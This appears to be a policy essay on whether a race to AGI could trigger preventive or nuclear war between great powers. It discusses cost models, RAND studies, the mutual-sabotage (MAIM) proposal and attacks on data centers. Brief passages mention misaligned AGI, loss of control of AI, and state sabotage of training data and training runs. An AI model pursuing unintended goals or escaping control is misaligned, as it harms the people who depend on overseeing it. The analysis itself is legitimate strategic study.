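If AI eliminated the costs in the first two rows, production and launch costs would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. To make rockets ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that component prices also include a lot of engineering labor. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

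He acknowledges, though, that star trackers are expensive partly because companies make too few of them to spread out the cost of design and testing. A state that ordered tens of thousands of satellites or interceptors would spread those costs with or without AI. Part of the saving he attributes to AI would therefore come from mass production, and he considers China's industrial capacity stronger than America's.

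Other costs depend little on intellectual work. Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the price of an American ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor also needs a silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labor and materials. The combined price would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four, unless the military grouped interceptors in batteries to share the cost of silos. Pimpale also expects slow physical experiments to limit the pace of research however capable AI becomes, and he is unsure whether AI can supply the practical know-how that mass production requires. A tenfold saving on electronics and satellites seems plausible, but his figures do not support one for everything a first strike would need.

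### Whether cheaper weapons answer the testing problem

Fearon objected that nobody can test a disarming strike beforehand. Cheaper hardware partly addresses this problem because the leading state could test its interceptors and sensors much more often and afford far more of them than it expected to need.

Missile defense would also mean that the strike doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden targets had only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If its missile defense had a 90 percent chance of stopping everything fired by each surviving target, its chance of escaping retaliation altogether would rise to 90 percent.

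However, a surviving submarine could fire 80 warheads or more, and stopping them all is much harder than stopping one. The calculation also treats failures as independent. If the rival has a decoy that the interceptors misidentify as a warhead, ten thousand of them may fail in the same way. Extra interceptors protect against random faults but not against the attacker's wrong beliefs about its rival, which it cannot discover by testing only its own equipment. Pimpale gives reasons to think that a disarming strike could become affordable, but much less reason to think that a leader could know it would work.

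### What the lagging state could do

Pimpale's ratio shifts in the leading state's favor because he assumes that AI lowers only that state's costs. But the lagging state would have AI too. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at about seven months. If China could make the same savings seven months after the United States, the American cost advantage would last only those seven months, while he thinks a disarming capability would take two to five years to achieve. His argument therefore needs a larger lead, which he thinks could develop because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories. He expects Russia, which has no significant AI industry, to depend on open models several years behind the best.

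Even partial savings would help the lagging state. If older AI cut the cost of its missiles from $1 million to $250,000 each, and stopping each one took four $100,000 interceptors, it could again force its rival to spend more on interceptors than it spent on missiles. The lagging state could also use cheap countermeasures that need little AI, such as the nets and decoys that Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend.

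The AI Frontiers commentary considers three other responses. The lagging state could build more weapons and keep more of them on alert, which would work until the leading state caught up. It could propose a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that militaries use for AI research, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading state to accept limits that would help only its rival. Or it could attack the leading state's AI development by disrupting supply chains, corrupting training data, sabotaging training runs or, at the extreme, bombing data centers, which he thinks would probably start a war. He expects such attacks to work only if they come before the rival has trained sufficiently capable systems. A lagging state that accepted his argument would therefore have to act before the threat to its deterrent had materialized.

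## The view that fear of being disarmed is enough to revive preventive war

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. On a third view, war could come whichever of them is right, because a government has to decide whether to attack before it can find out. If its leaders expect to lose their deterrent in three years, they may prefer to strike this year.

A secure deterrent normally makes war less attractive, but a state that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to attack soon. While its submarines and missiles are safe, the lagging state can sabotage or bomb its rival's AI program and still deter the most extreme retaliation. Once it loses them, it can no longer attack under their protection or resist the rival's demands. This is another form of the commitment problem, in which the declining advantage is the ability to retaliate.

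### Why beliefs may matter more than capabilities

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails, meaning that they decide to use force despite the risks. He thinks that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less to this decision than what leaders believe about it. For example, enthusiasts have claimed that AGI could provide defenses capable of stopping a large nuclear attack, and a leader who believed them would have reason to worry even if such defenses were impossible.

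Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks that if a state believed its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent, the urge to strike first could become "overwhelming", even if its information were incomplete. He calls this preemptive war, though a state acting on such a forecast would be starting a preventive one. He considers the Cold War a poor guide because the superpowers had a long time to get used to mutual assured destruction and build contacts between their militaries, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. That seems too fast for the weapons themselves to change, since a new AI model does not itself deploy missile interceptors, but a government's expectations can change that quickly.

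Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. A fast and open race might therefore be safer than a slow one. It would leave less time for suspicion, but also less time for a frightened state to protect its missiles. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its capabilities may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not.

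In the Lawfare article *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib are unsure that AGI could disable nuclear weapons, which rely on decades-old technology and do not connect to a network. They argue that if leaders thought it could, nuclear states might take very risky steps to preserve their ability to retaliate, but they do not predict that the lagging state would attack. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. If they are right, fear of being disarmed will raise the risk of accidental and preemptive war before it leads any state to start a preventive war.

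It is also unclear how many leaders hold the necessary beliefs. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China can probably follow American progress closely because American security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. But the study also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Perry World House expects preventive conflict to be unlikely if policymakers conclude that AGI's military effects will be limited.

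### When an attack would look worthwhile

A simple inequality, which is an illustration and does not come from any of these authors, helps to separate the things a frightened leader would have to estimate. An attack looks better than doing nothing only if

*c* + *rD* < (*q* − *q*′)*L*.

The left side is the expected cost of attacking. The right side is the amount by which the attack reduces the expected loss from later subjugation. (The chance of retaliation, called *q* in the first example, is now *r*.)

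| Quantity | Meaning | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | Direct cost of the attack | 5 | The method, since sabotage costs far less than a missile campaign |
| *r* | Chance of nuclear retaliation | 0.5 or 0.1 | Whether the victim can identify the attacker, how much damage it suffers and what it is willing to risk |
| *D* | Damage from retaliation | 100 | How many of the victim's warheads survive and reach their targets |
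| *q* | Chance of later subjugation without an attack | 0.6 | Whether AGI can disarm the state, and what the rival would do with that power |
| *q*′ | Chance of later subjugation after an attack | 0.4 | How long the attack delays the rival, and how hostile it makes the rival |
| *L* | Loss from subjugation | 100 | How leaders value sovereignty and their own hold on power |

With these figures, the attack reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the chance of retaliation is 50 percent, attacking adds an expected loss of 5 + 50 = 55 and is not worthwhile. If the chance is 10 percent, it adds 5 + 10 = 15 and looks worthwhile. The break-even point is 15 percent, far below the 54 percent in the earlier example of a desperate state. That example assumed that subjugation was certain without an attack and impossible after one, whereas a real attack might only delay it.

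A leader cannot choose these quantities separately. Covert sabotage carries little risk of retaliation but may delay the rival by only a few months. Suppose it involves a direct loss of 1, has a 1 percent chance of provoking retaliation and lowers the chance of subjugation from 60 to 57 percent. If retaliation and subjugation are each a loss of 100, sabotage has an expected loss of 2 and a benefit of 3. Destroying the rival's whole AI industry might lower the chance of subjugation to 10 percent, a benefit of 50. But if that involves a direct loss of 15 and a 60 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 75. On these figures, a worried state would choose sabotage.

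Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but he doubts that either side can know in advance where the threshold lies. The risk also grows with repetition. A state that carries out twenty acts of sabotage, each with an independent 1 percent chance of provoking retaliation, has an 18 percent chance of provoking it at least once.

A leading state might hope to deter such attacks by threatening to damage the attacker's AI program in return. Mueller thinks this threat would often be too weak, because a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own program to ruin a better one. The leading state would have to threaten something worse, and more severe threats are harder to believe.

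### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied this decision for RAND. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables they use:

1. the characteristics of the expected shift in power
2. the effectiveness of the different preventive strategies
3. the costs of those strategies
4. how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

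In the inequality, the shift in power determines *q* and *L*, effectiveness determines *q*′, and the costs are *c* and *rD*. A leader who thinks conflict is inevitable will also assign a higher value to *q*.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead. Import AI infers that experts who persuade governments that AGI will be extremely powerful may also be making an attack more likely.

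After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same pattern.

This doesn't fit well with the third view, which expects the lagging state to attack. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it to make an attack easier or harder to trace, while the lagging state has to act on a forecast. But the state with AGI has less at stake. If its rival caught up, the balance between them would be restored, which is much less frightening than the subjugation the lagging state fears.

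The two kinds of attack could also encourage each other. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state with AGI might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals develop their own. A lagging state that expected such a war would have to weigh attacking now against being attacked later. Let *r*₀ be the chance that it suffers nuclear war even if it waits. Attacking then raises its risk only by *r* − *r*₀, and the left side of the inequality becomes *c* + (*r* − *r*₀)*D*. If *r* is 0.5 and *r*₀ is 0.4, the expected loss falls from 55 to 15, and an attack that had looked foolish looks worthwhile. The belief that a rival will attack later may be the most dangerous of those Burdette and Demelash identify, because a leader convinced that war is coming will discount the danger of starting one.

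### Whether leaders would rank lost sovereignty with nuclear war

The example above sets *L* equal to *D*, so it treats subjugation as equal in harm to nuclear retaliation. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that AGI is unsafe but race to build it anyway, because defeat and the loss of sovereignty are "viewed as the worse outcome". On this account, mutual assured destruction no longer deters anyone.

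The mathematics comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, and concerns the decision to deploy an unsafe AGI, not the decision to start a war. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and *D* the harm to everyone if it is not. If the second state gains nothing, the two payoffs are

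first state: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second state: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But going first has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *I* at 10, *D* at 1,000 and π at 0.5, these thresholds are 20 and 1,020. For any prize between them, each state rushes to deploy AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as *D* grows.

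Tan himself says that a nuclear standoff works differently. A state that refrains from a first strike normally avoids retaliation, so the damage does not cancel and only the higher threshold applies, as in his formula for a first strike. The damage would cancel in preventive war only if a state faced the same risk of nuclear war whether it attacked or waited (*r*₀ = *r*). The suicide region is therefore poor evidence that a lagging state would risk nuclear war to stop its rival.

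In Tan's equations, the second state's position is worth zero if the first state's AGI works and −*D* if it fails. Catastrophe is therefore the worst outcome, so the equations do not show that leaders fear subjugation more. States race in the model because waiting would not protect them from catastrophe.

Leaders might still see subjugation as a very bad outcome. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think states might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves rapidly. A country can recover from foreign domination more easily than from the loss of its cities, but an authoritarian leader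 may expect to lose power, and perhaps his life, in either case.

In the inequality, this ranking matters less than the chance of retaliation. At a 50 percent chance, attacking would make sense only if leaders considered subjugation almost three times as bad as nuclear retaliation (*L* above 275). At a 10 percent chance, it would make sense even if they considered subjugation only about three-quarters as bad (*L* above 75).

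### RAND's models and crisis exercises

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual sabotage 2, while a state that sabotages a restrained rival gets 4 and leaves the rival 1. Each state gains by sabotaging whether or not its rival does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

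Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, all of which make the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is somewhat surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

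RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has a similar result. In Tan's summary, cooperation on safe development can be stable when the expected harm from a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of getting there first. Tan objects that this describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own model starts with the race under way. All three models formalize assumptions about what states want, so they cannot show how likely war is. But Root's first game supports the idea that a state can be tempted to interfere with a rival without an unusual fear of being disarmed.

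*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND crisis simulation in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The exercises are modest evidence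 for Mueller's claim, since people who faced the same scenario gave different advice depending on what they believed about AGI. They are weaker evidence about war, because advisers in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences and nobody has comparable results for Chinese leaders.

### Repairing the deterrent instead

The inequality compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a state that fears for its deterrent can also repair it, for example by building decoys or moving its missiles more often. If repair is cheap and effective, attacking is a mistake even when it is better than doing nothing.

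Suppose repair costs 10 and lowers the chance of subjugation from 0.6 to 0.3. Repair is then worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the lagging state, while the attack with a 10 percent chance of retaliation is worth only 20 − 15 = 5. Attacking after the repair would not make sense either. If the attack still cut the remaining danger by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, its benefit would be 10 and its cost 15.

Repair also leaves a state much better off if AGI turns out to be less powerful than its leaders feared. They will have wasted some money on decoys, whereas an attack would have risked nuclear war for nothing. Repair also does not require knowing where the rival's best AI systems are or how close they are to AGI.

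China has further reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage and then use the technology more effectively. An attack would jeopardize that plan by damaging the research China hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Both the prospect of copying AGI and the doubt about American control would lower *q*.

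If its deterrent held, a state that lost the race would mainly lose influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib think, for example, that a United States without AGI probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a serious loss, but most governments would not risk their cities to prevent it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn, however, that some repairs are themselves dangerous. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the United States might delegate launch authority in case AI-controlled drones assassinated the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defense could not prevent. If a dead hand had a 2 percent chance each year of starting a nuclear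 war by mistake, the risk over ten years would be about 18 percent. If the damage from that war is valued at 100, this risk would reduce the value of the repair from 20 to about 2, less than the value of the attack.

The leading state could make both attacks and dangerous repairs less likely by reassuring its rival. Mueller mentions joint research, greater openness about its intentions and even leaving its own AI facilities vulnerable to attack. But a state that leaves its data centers exposed gives up protecting them, and its rival would still have to trust it not to change its policy later. Other RAND work puts more weight on preparation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying to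 restrict the pace of AI progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

The case for repair is weakest when time is short. If leaders think their deterrent will fail in two years and repairs will take four, an attack that delayed the rival by two years could appeal to them as a way to gain the time they needed. It could appeal even if they did not believe it would stop AGI for good. They might choose sabotage over missiles because a short delay would be enough.

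## Whether an attack on data centers would bring nuclear retaliation

A state that has lost some data centers still has its cities, and it would put them at risk by firing nuclear missiles at the attacker. The attacker knows this and may doubt that the victim would fire. Nikita Lalwani called a first strike between nuclear powers "suicidal", but she was not describing a conventional raid on a few buildings. The word fits such a raid only if the victim would escalate, if necessary to nuclear weapons, which is the second premise of the deterrence argument.

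Cold War strategists also struggled to make nuclear threats believable. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own soil is easier to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, but a data center is worth much less than Paris.

### Threats that leave something to chance

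Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a state can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war even if nobody wants one, rather than threaten to choose nuclear war. After losing its data centers, for example, a state might bomb the attacker's data centers and put its own nuclear forces on alert. It could credibly threaten both steps because neither is suicidal, but each would raise the chance that a false alarm or a nervous commander turned the crisis into a nuclear war.

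In the previous section's example, an attack with a benefit of 20 was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 15 percent. To deter it, the victim must be willing to let the risk of nuclear war rise above that level. In the auction model, the highest risk a state will accept is *v*/(*v* + *C*), where *v* is the value it places on what is at stake and *C* is the harm from nuclear war. If *C* is 100, a victim that values its AI program at 10 will accept a risk of up to 9 percent, which is too low to deter the attack. A victim that values the program at 30 will accept up to 23 percent, which is enough.

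Schelling's answer therefore works only if the victim cares greatly about what it has lost. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power probably would care that much. But the lagging state might share that expectation and so want the attack more. If the benefit to the attacker rose from 20 to 40, the victim would have to accept a risk of more than 35 percent to deter the attack.

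The Cuban missile crisis included the kind of accident Schelling had in mind. On its most dangerous day, an American spy plane on a routine air-sampling mission strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word". *Against racing to AGI* applies the remark to AI. States can deter each other's AI projects without fighting only if the important people on both sides already believe that pressing ahead risks sabotage or war, and some of them may not.

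### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability–instability paradox. If two states are sure that a nuclear war would destroy them both, each can be fairly confident that the other will not start one over something small. Secure arsenals may therefore make smaller attacks less risky for the attacker.

The paradox complicates the deterrence argument, which requires the victim's nuclear weapons to survive an attack. If the attacker's weapons are equally secure, nuclear retaliation would lead to the victim's destruction too, so the victim has less reason to escalate. Mutual vulnerability could therefore prevent nuclear war and still leave data centers open to attack.

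The risk of nuclear retaliation also depends on when the attack comes. If AI has made the victim doubt its own deterrent, it may mistake a small raid for the start of a disarming strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons. A limited attack would therefore be safest for a lagging state early on, while both arsenals are secure. But that is also when its leaders have the least reason to believe that their rival's AI threatens them.

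Snyder and Schelling guessed differently about how easily limited fighting escalates, and statistics have not settled the question. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Earlier work had suggested that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, and the gap between these results is a sign of how few cases there are to study.

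### The claim that states will sabotage each other's AI projects

The best-known argument that nuclear weapons will not protect AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, because a state would fear for its survival whether its rival controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. States would start with covert sabotage and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. Since every large project is vulnerable, they argue, no state would dare to bid for dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

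The threat is usable only if some of these attacks would stop short of nuclear war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM would be stable. Michael Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to tell when an attack was justified. Each would watch the other with something close to paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the Cold War superpowers were relatively safe because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to do so.

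Rehman and his colleagues also thought the threat might be too weak. A state that halts its AI program under threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published *Refining MAIM*, makes a similar objection. If they are right, a state that wanted to stop a determined rival would have to threaten more than the rival's AI program, which would increase the danger of nuclear war.

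Oscar Delaney's study for IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the MAIM argument into three steps and gives his own probability for each:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

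Multiplying the three gives 25 percent, his estimate that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which he does not calculate, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This would not necessarily mean war, since the attack might be a cyberattack and the United States might just move its computers underground. But his 60 percent for the second step implies that he does not think every attack on an AI program would be suicidal.

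Delaney lists fear of escalation among the main reasons China might hold back. AI facilities matter so much to economic and military power that Washington might see an attack on them as more aggressive than Beijing intended. Wildeford and Delaney give this fear more weight in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that the United States could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

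Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the dangers critics describe mostly come from a race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to agree on warnings, graduated steps and ways to verify each other's activities. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They think the line need not be exact, because American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test that threat.

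That last example seems to help their critics more, because if a vague nuclear threat can protect power stations from cyberattack, a similar threat might protect data centers, and then the sabotage on which MAIM depends would not happen. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger argument when they say that the race itself is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concludes that both an unrestrained race and a regime of mutual sabotage would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but it does not say which would raise it more. The danger of the race, however, does not show how likely an attack is to stay limited.

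Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that sabotage can disrupt a project even if the victim never learns who did it. Anonymity should make retaliation less likely, though the victim might guess wrong and retaliate against an uninvolved state.

### What governments say in their nuclear doctrines

The United States has never promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to nuclear attack. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said it might consider nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian infrastructure and on American nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. Wildeford and Delaney take this to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, although the passage does not mention cyberattacks by name. The Biden administration set a higher bar for nuclear use in its 2022 review, but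 still intended nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences.

In August 2026, the Pentagon was drafting a new strategy for a regional war with China or Russia that would rely much more on short-range tactical nuclear weapons, according to an NBC News report described in *They Built AI. Now They're Building Bunkers* (Figliuzzi, 2026). These weapons would give a president options between a conventional reply and the destruction of cities. The threat of a small nuclear reply is more credible than the threat of a large one, but nobody knows whether the exchange would stay small.

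An attacker would have to consider several conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine, besides a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. One is action against important state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Another is reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed Russia's border. Russia also says it will treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

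China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first has no stated exceptions, but some Chinese military writing is less absolute. A 2004 textbook for the force that operates China's missiles discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large dams or major cities. The Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on the Chinese military that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike.

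None of these documents lists an attack on AI facilities as grounds for nuclear retaliation. An attacker could reasonably infer that hitting nuclear forces is more dangerous than hitting data centers, but little more. Governments write doctrine partly to frighten their rivals, and they have a reason to keep it vague. They have also not retaliated with nuclear weapons after some attacks that seemed to meet their own conditions for doing so.

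### Attacks that brought no nuclear reply

Nuclear and non-nuclear states have several times attacked a nuclear power's forces or territory without provoking nuclear retaliation.

| Case | Attacker had nuclear weapons | Hit undisputed home territory | Hit nuclear-related targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ussuri River clashes, 1969 | Yes | No | No |
| Kargil, 1999 | Yes | No | No |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
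| Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers, October 2026 | No | Yes | No |

In 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, starting clashes that killed dozens of Soviet soldiers and an uncertain number of Chinese. The fighting on the river remained conventional, although Soviet leaders considered attacking China's nuclear sites later that year. An uninhabited island has little in common with a national AI program, except that either can become a test of resolve, as the island did for both governments.

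Kargil is the standard example of the stability–instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in about two months of fighting that killed around a thousand soldiers or more. The Indian government forbade its air force to cross the line. But the political scientist Paul Kapur thinks Pakistan was relying on the danger of nuclear escalation to restrain India and bring in foreign mediators, which is closer to Schelling's idea than to Snyder's. Either way, India was defending remote territory and could recover it without attacking Pakistan itself.

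The conflict of May 2025 is a better comparison because both sides had nuclear weapons and struck each other's home territory. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's largest province. Pakistan replied with drones and missiles. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan indicated that the body in charge of its nuclear weapons would meet, but its defense minister then denied that it had met. The two countries stopped fighting the same day. As Snyder would have expected, they exchanged serious attacks without using nuclear weapons, but fear of escalation may have helped end the fighting within four days. However, India was not trying to destroy anything that Pakistan considered essential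 to its future.

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Some were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so Russia could have argued that the raid met its condition for nuclear use about disrupting a nuclear response, but it replied only with conventional weapons. The raid did not come close to disarming Russia, whose submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, and Russia had been using the same bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine. An attack on nuclear forces as part of a campaign against AI facilities would look much more threatening, because the victim would have to ask why the attacker wanted those forces disabled.

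### The attacks on Russian data centers

Ukraine's drones have since hit the kind of target that MAIM is about. In October 2026 they struck three of the six Russian data centers of Yandex, the country's leading internet company, within a week. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of the sites house the company's three AI supercomputers. The strikes also disrupted payments, taxis and email. Fire and smoke probably did serious damage to all three supercomputers, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that later strikes hit facilities of the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte, bringing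 the number of regions affected to five.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Volodymyr Zelensky called the attacks a response in kind to Russian strikes, which had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in September. In The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026), Vladimir Putin says that the Ukrainians "took the first step" and that Russia has begun to respond. The two leaders therefore disagreed about who had started the exchange.

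These attacks are good evidence that a nuclear power can lose its best AI computers to a foreign attack without using nuclear weapons. Russia's restraint is more striking because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But Russia had less to lose than the United States or China would. It was already in its fifth year of full-scale war and was not in the race for AGI, whereas a leading state attacked in peacetime would be losing something it thought might decide its future. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that Russian AI is three to five years behind the American and Chinese frontier, and expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race.

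Martin describes another precedent. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The data centers were American property, but they stood in other countries and Iran was already at war with the United States, so the strikes are a poor guide to how the United States would respond to a missile landing in Virginia.

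Five cases are also too few to show that such attacks are safe. If each attack in the table had carried a 15 percent chance of nuclear use, the break-even point in the earlier example, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of seeing no nuclear use at all. The cases do show that a conventional attack on a nuclear power does not automatically bring nuclear retaliation. It is therefore an overstatement to call a small attack on AI facilities suicidal, though it may be reckless.

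### Why the size of the attack matters

A few drones might destroy one data center, but stopping the AI program of a country like the United States could require hitting hundreds of targets. China would find this very hard with conventional weapons. Most of its conventional missiles cannot reach the American mainland, and the intercontinental missiles that can are built to carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon has suggested that China may be exploring conventional versions. If China launched them in large numbers, the United States would detect the launches but could not tell whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The president would have less than half an hour to decide how to respond, and might order nuclear retaliation before any data center had been hit.

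The United States could attack Chinese data centers with conventional cruise missiles and bombers, but a large campaign would probably begin with strikes on radars and air defenses. Chinese commanders might see these strikes as preparation for an attack on their nuclear forces, especially because their stored warheads are vulnerable to a surprise attack.

Delaney expects an attacker to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. Gradual escalation would make the attacker's intentions clearer, and the victim would be less likely to mistake the first blow for a disarming strike. But it would also give the victim time to disperse its computers and harden its facilities, so the next attack would have to be larger to cause the same delay.

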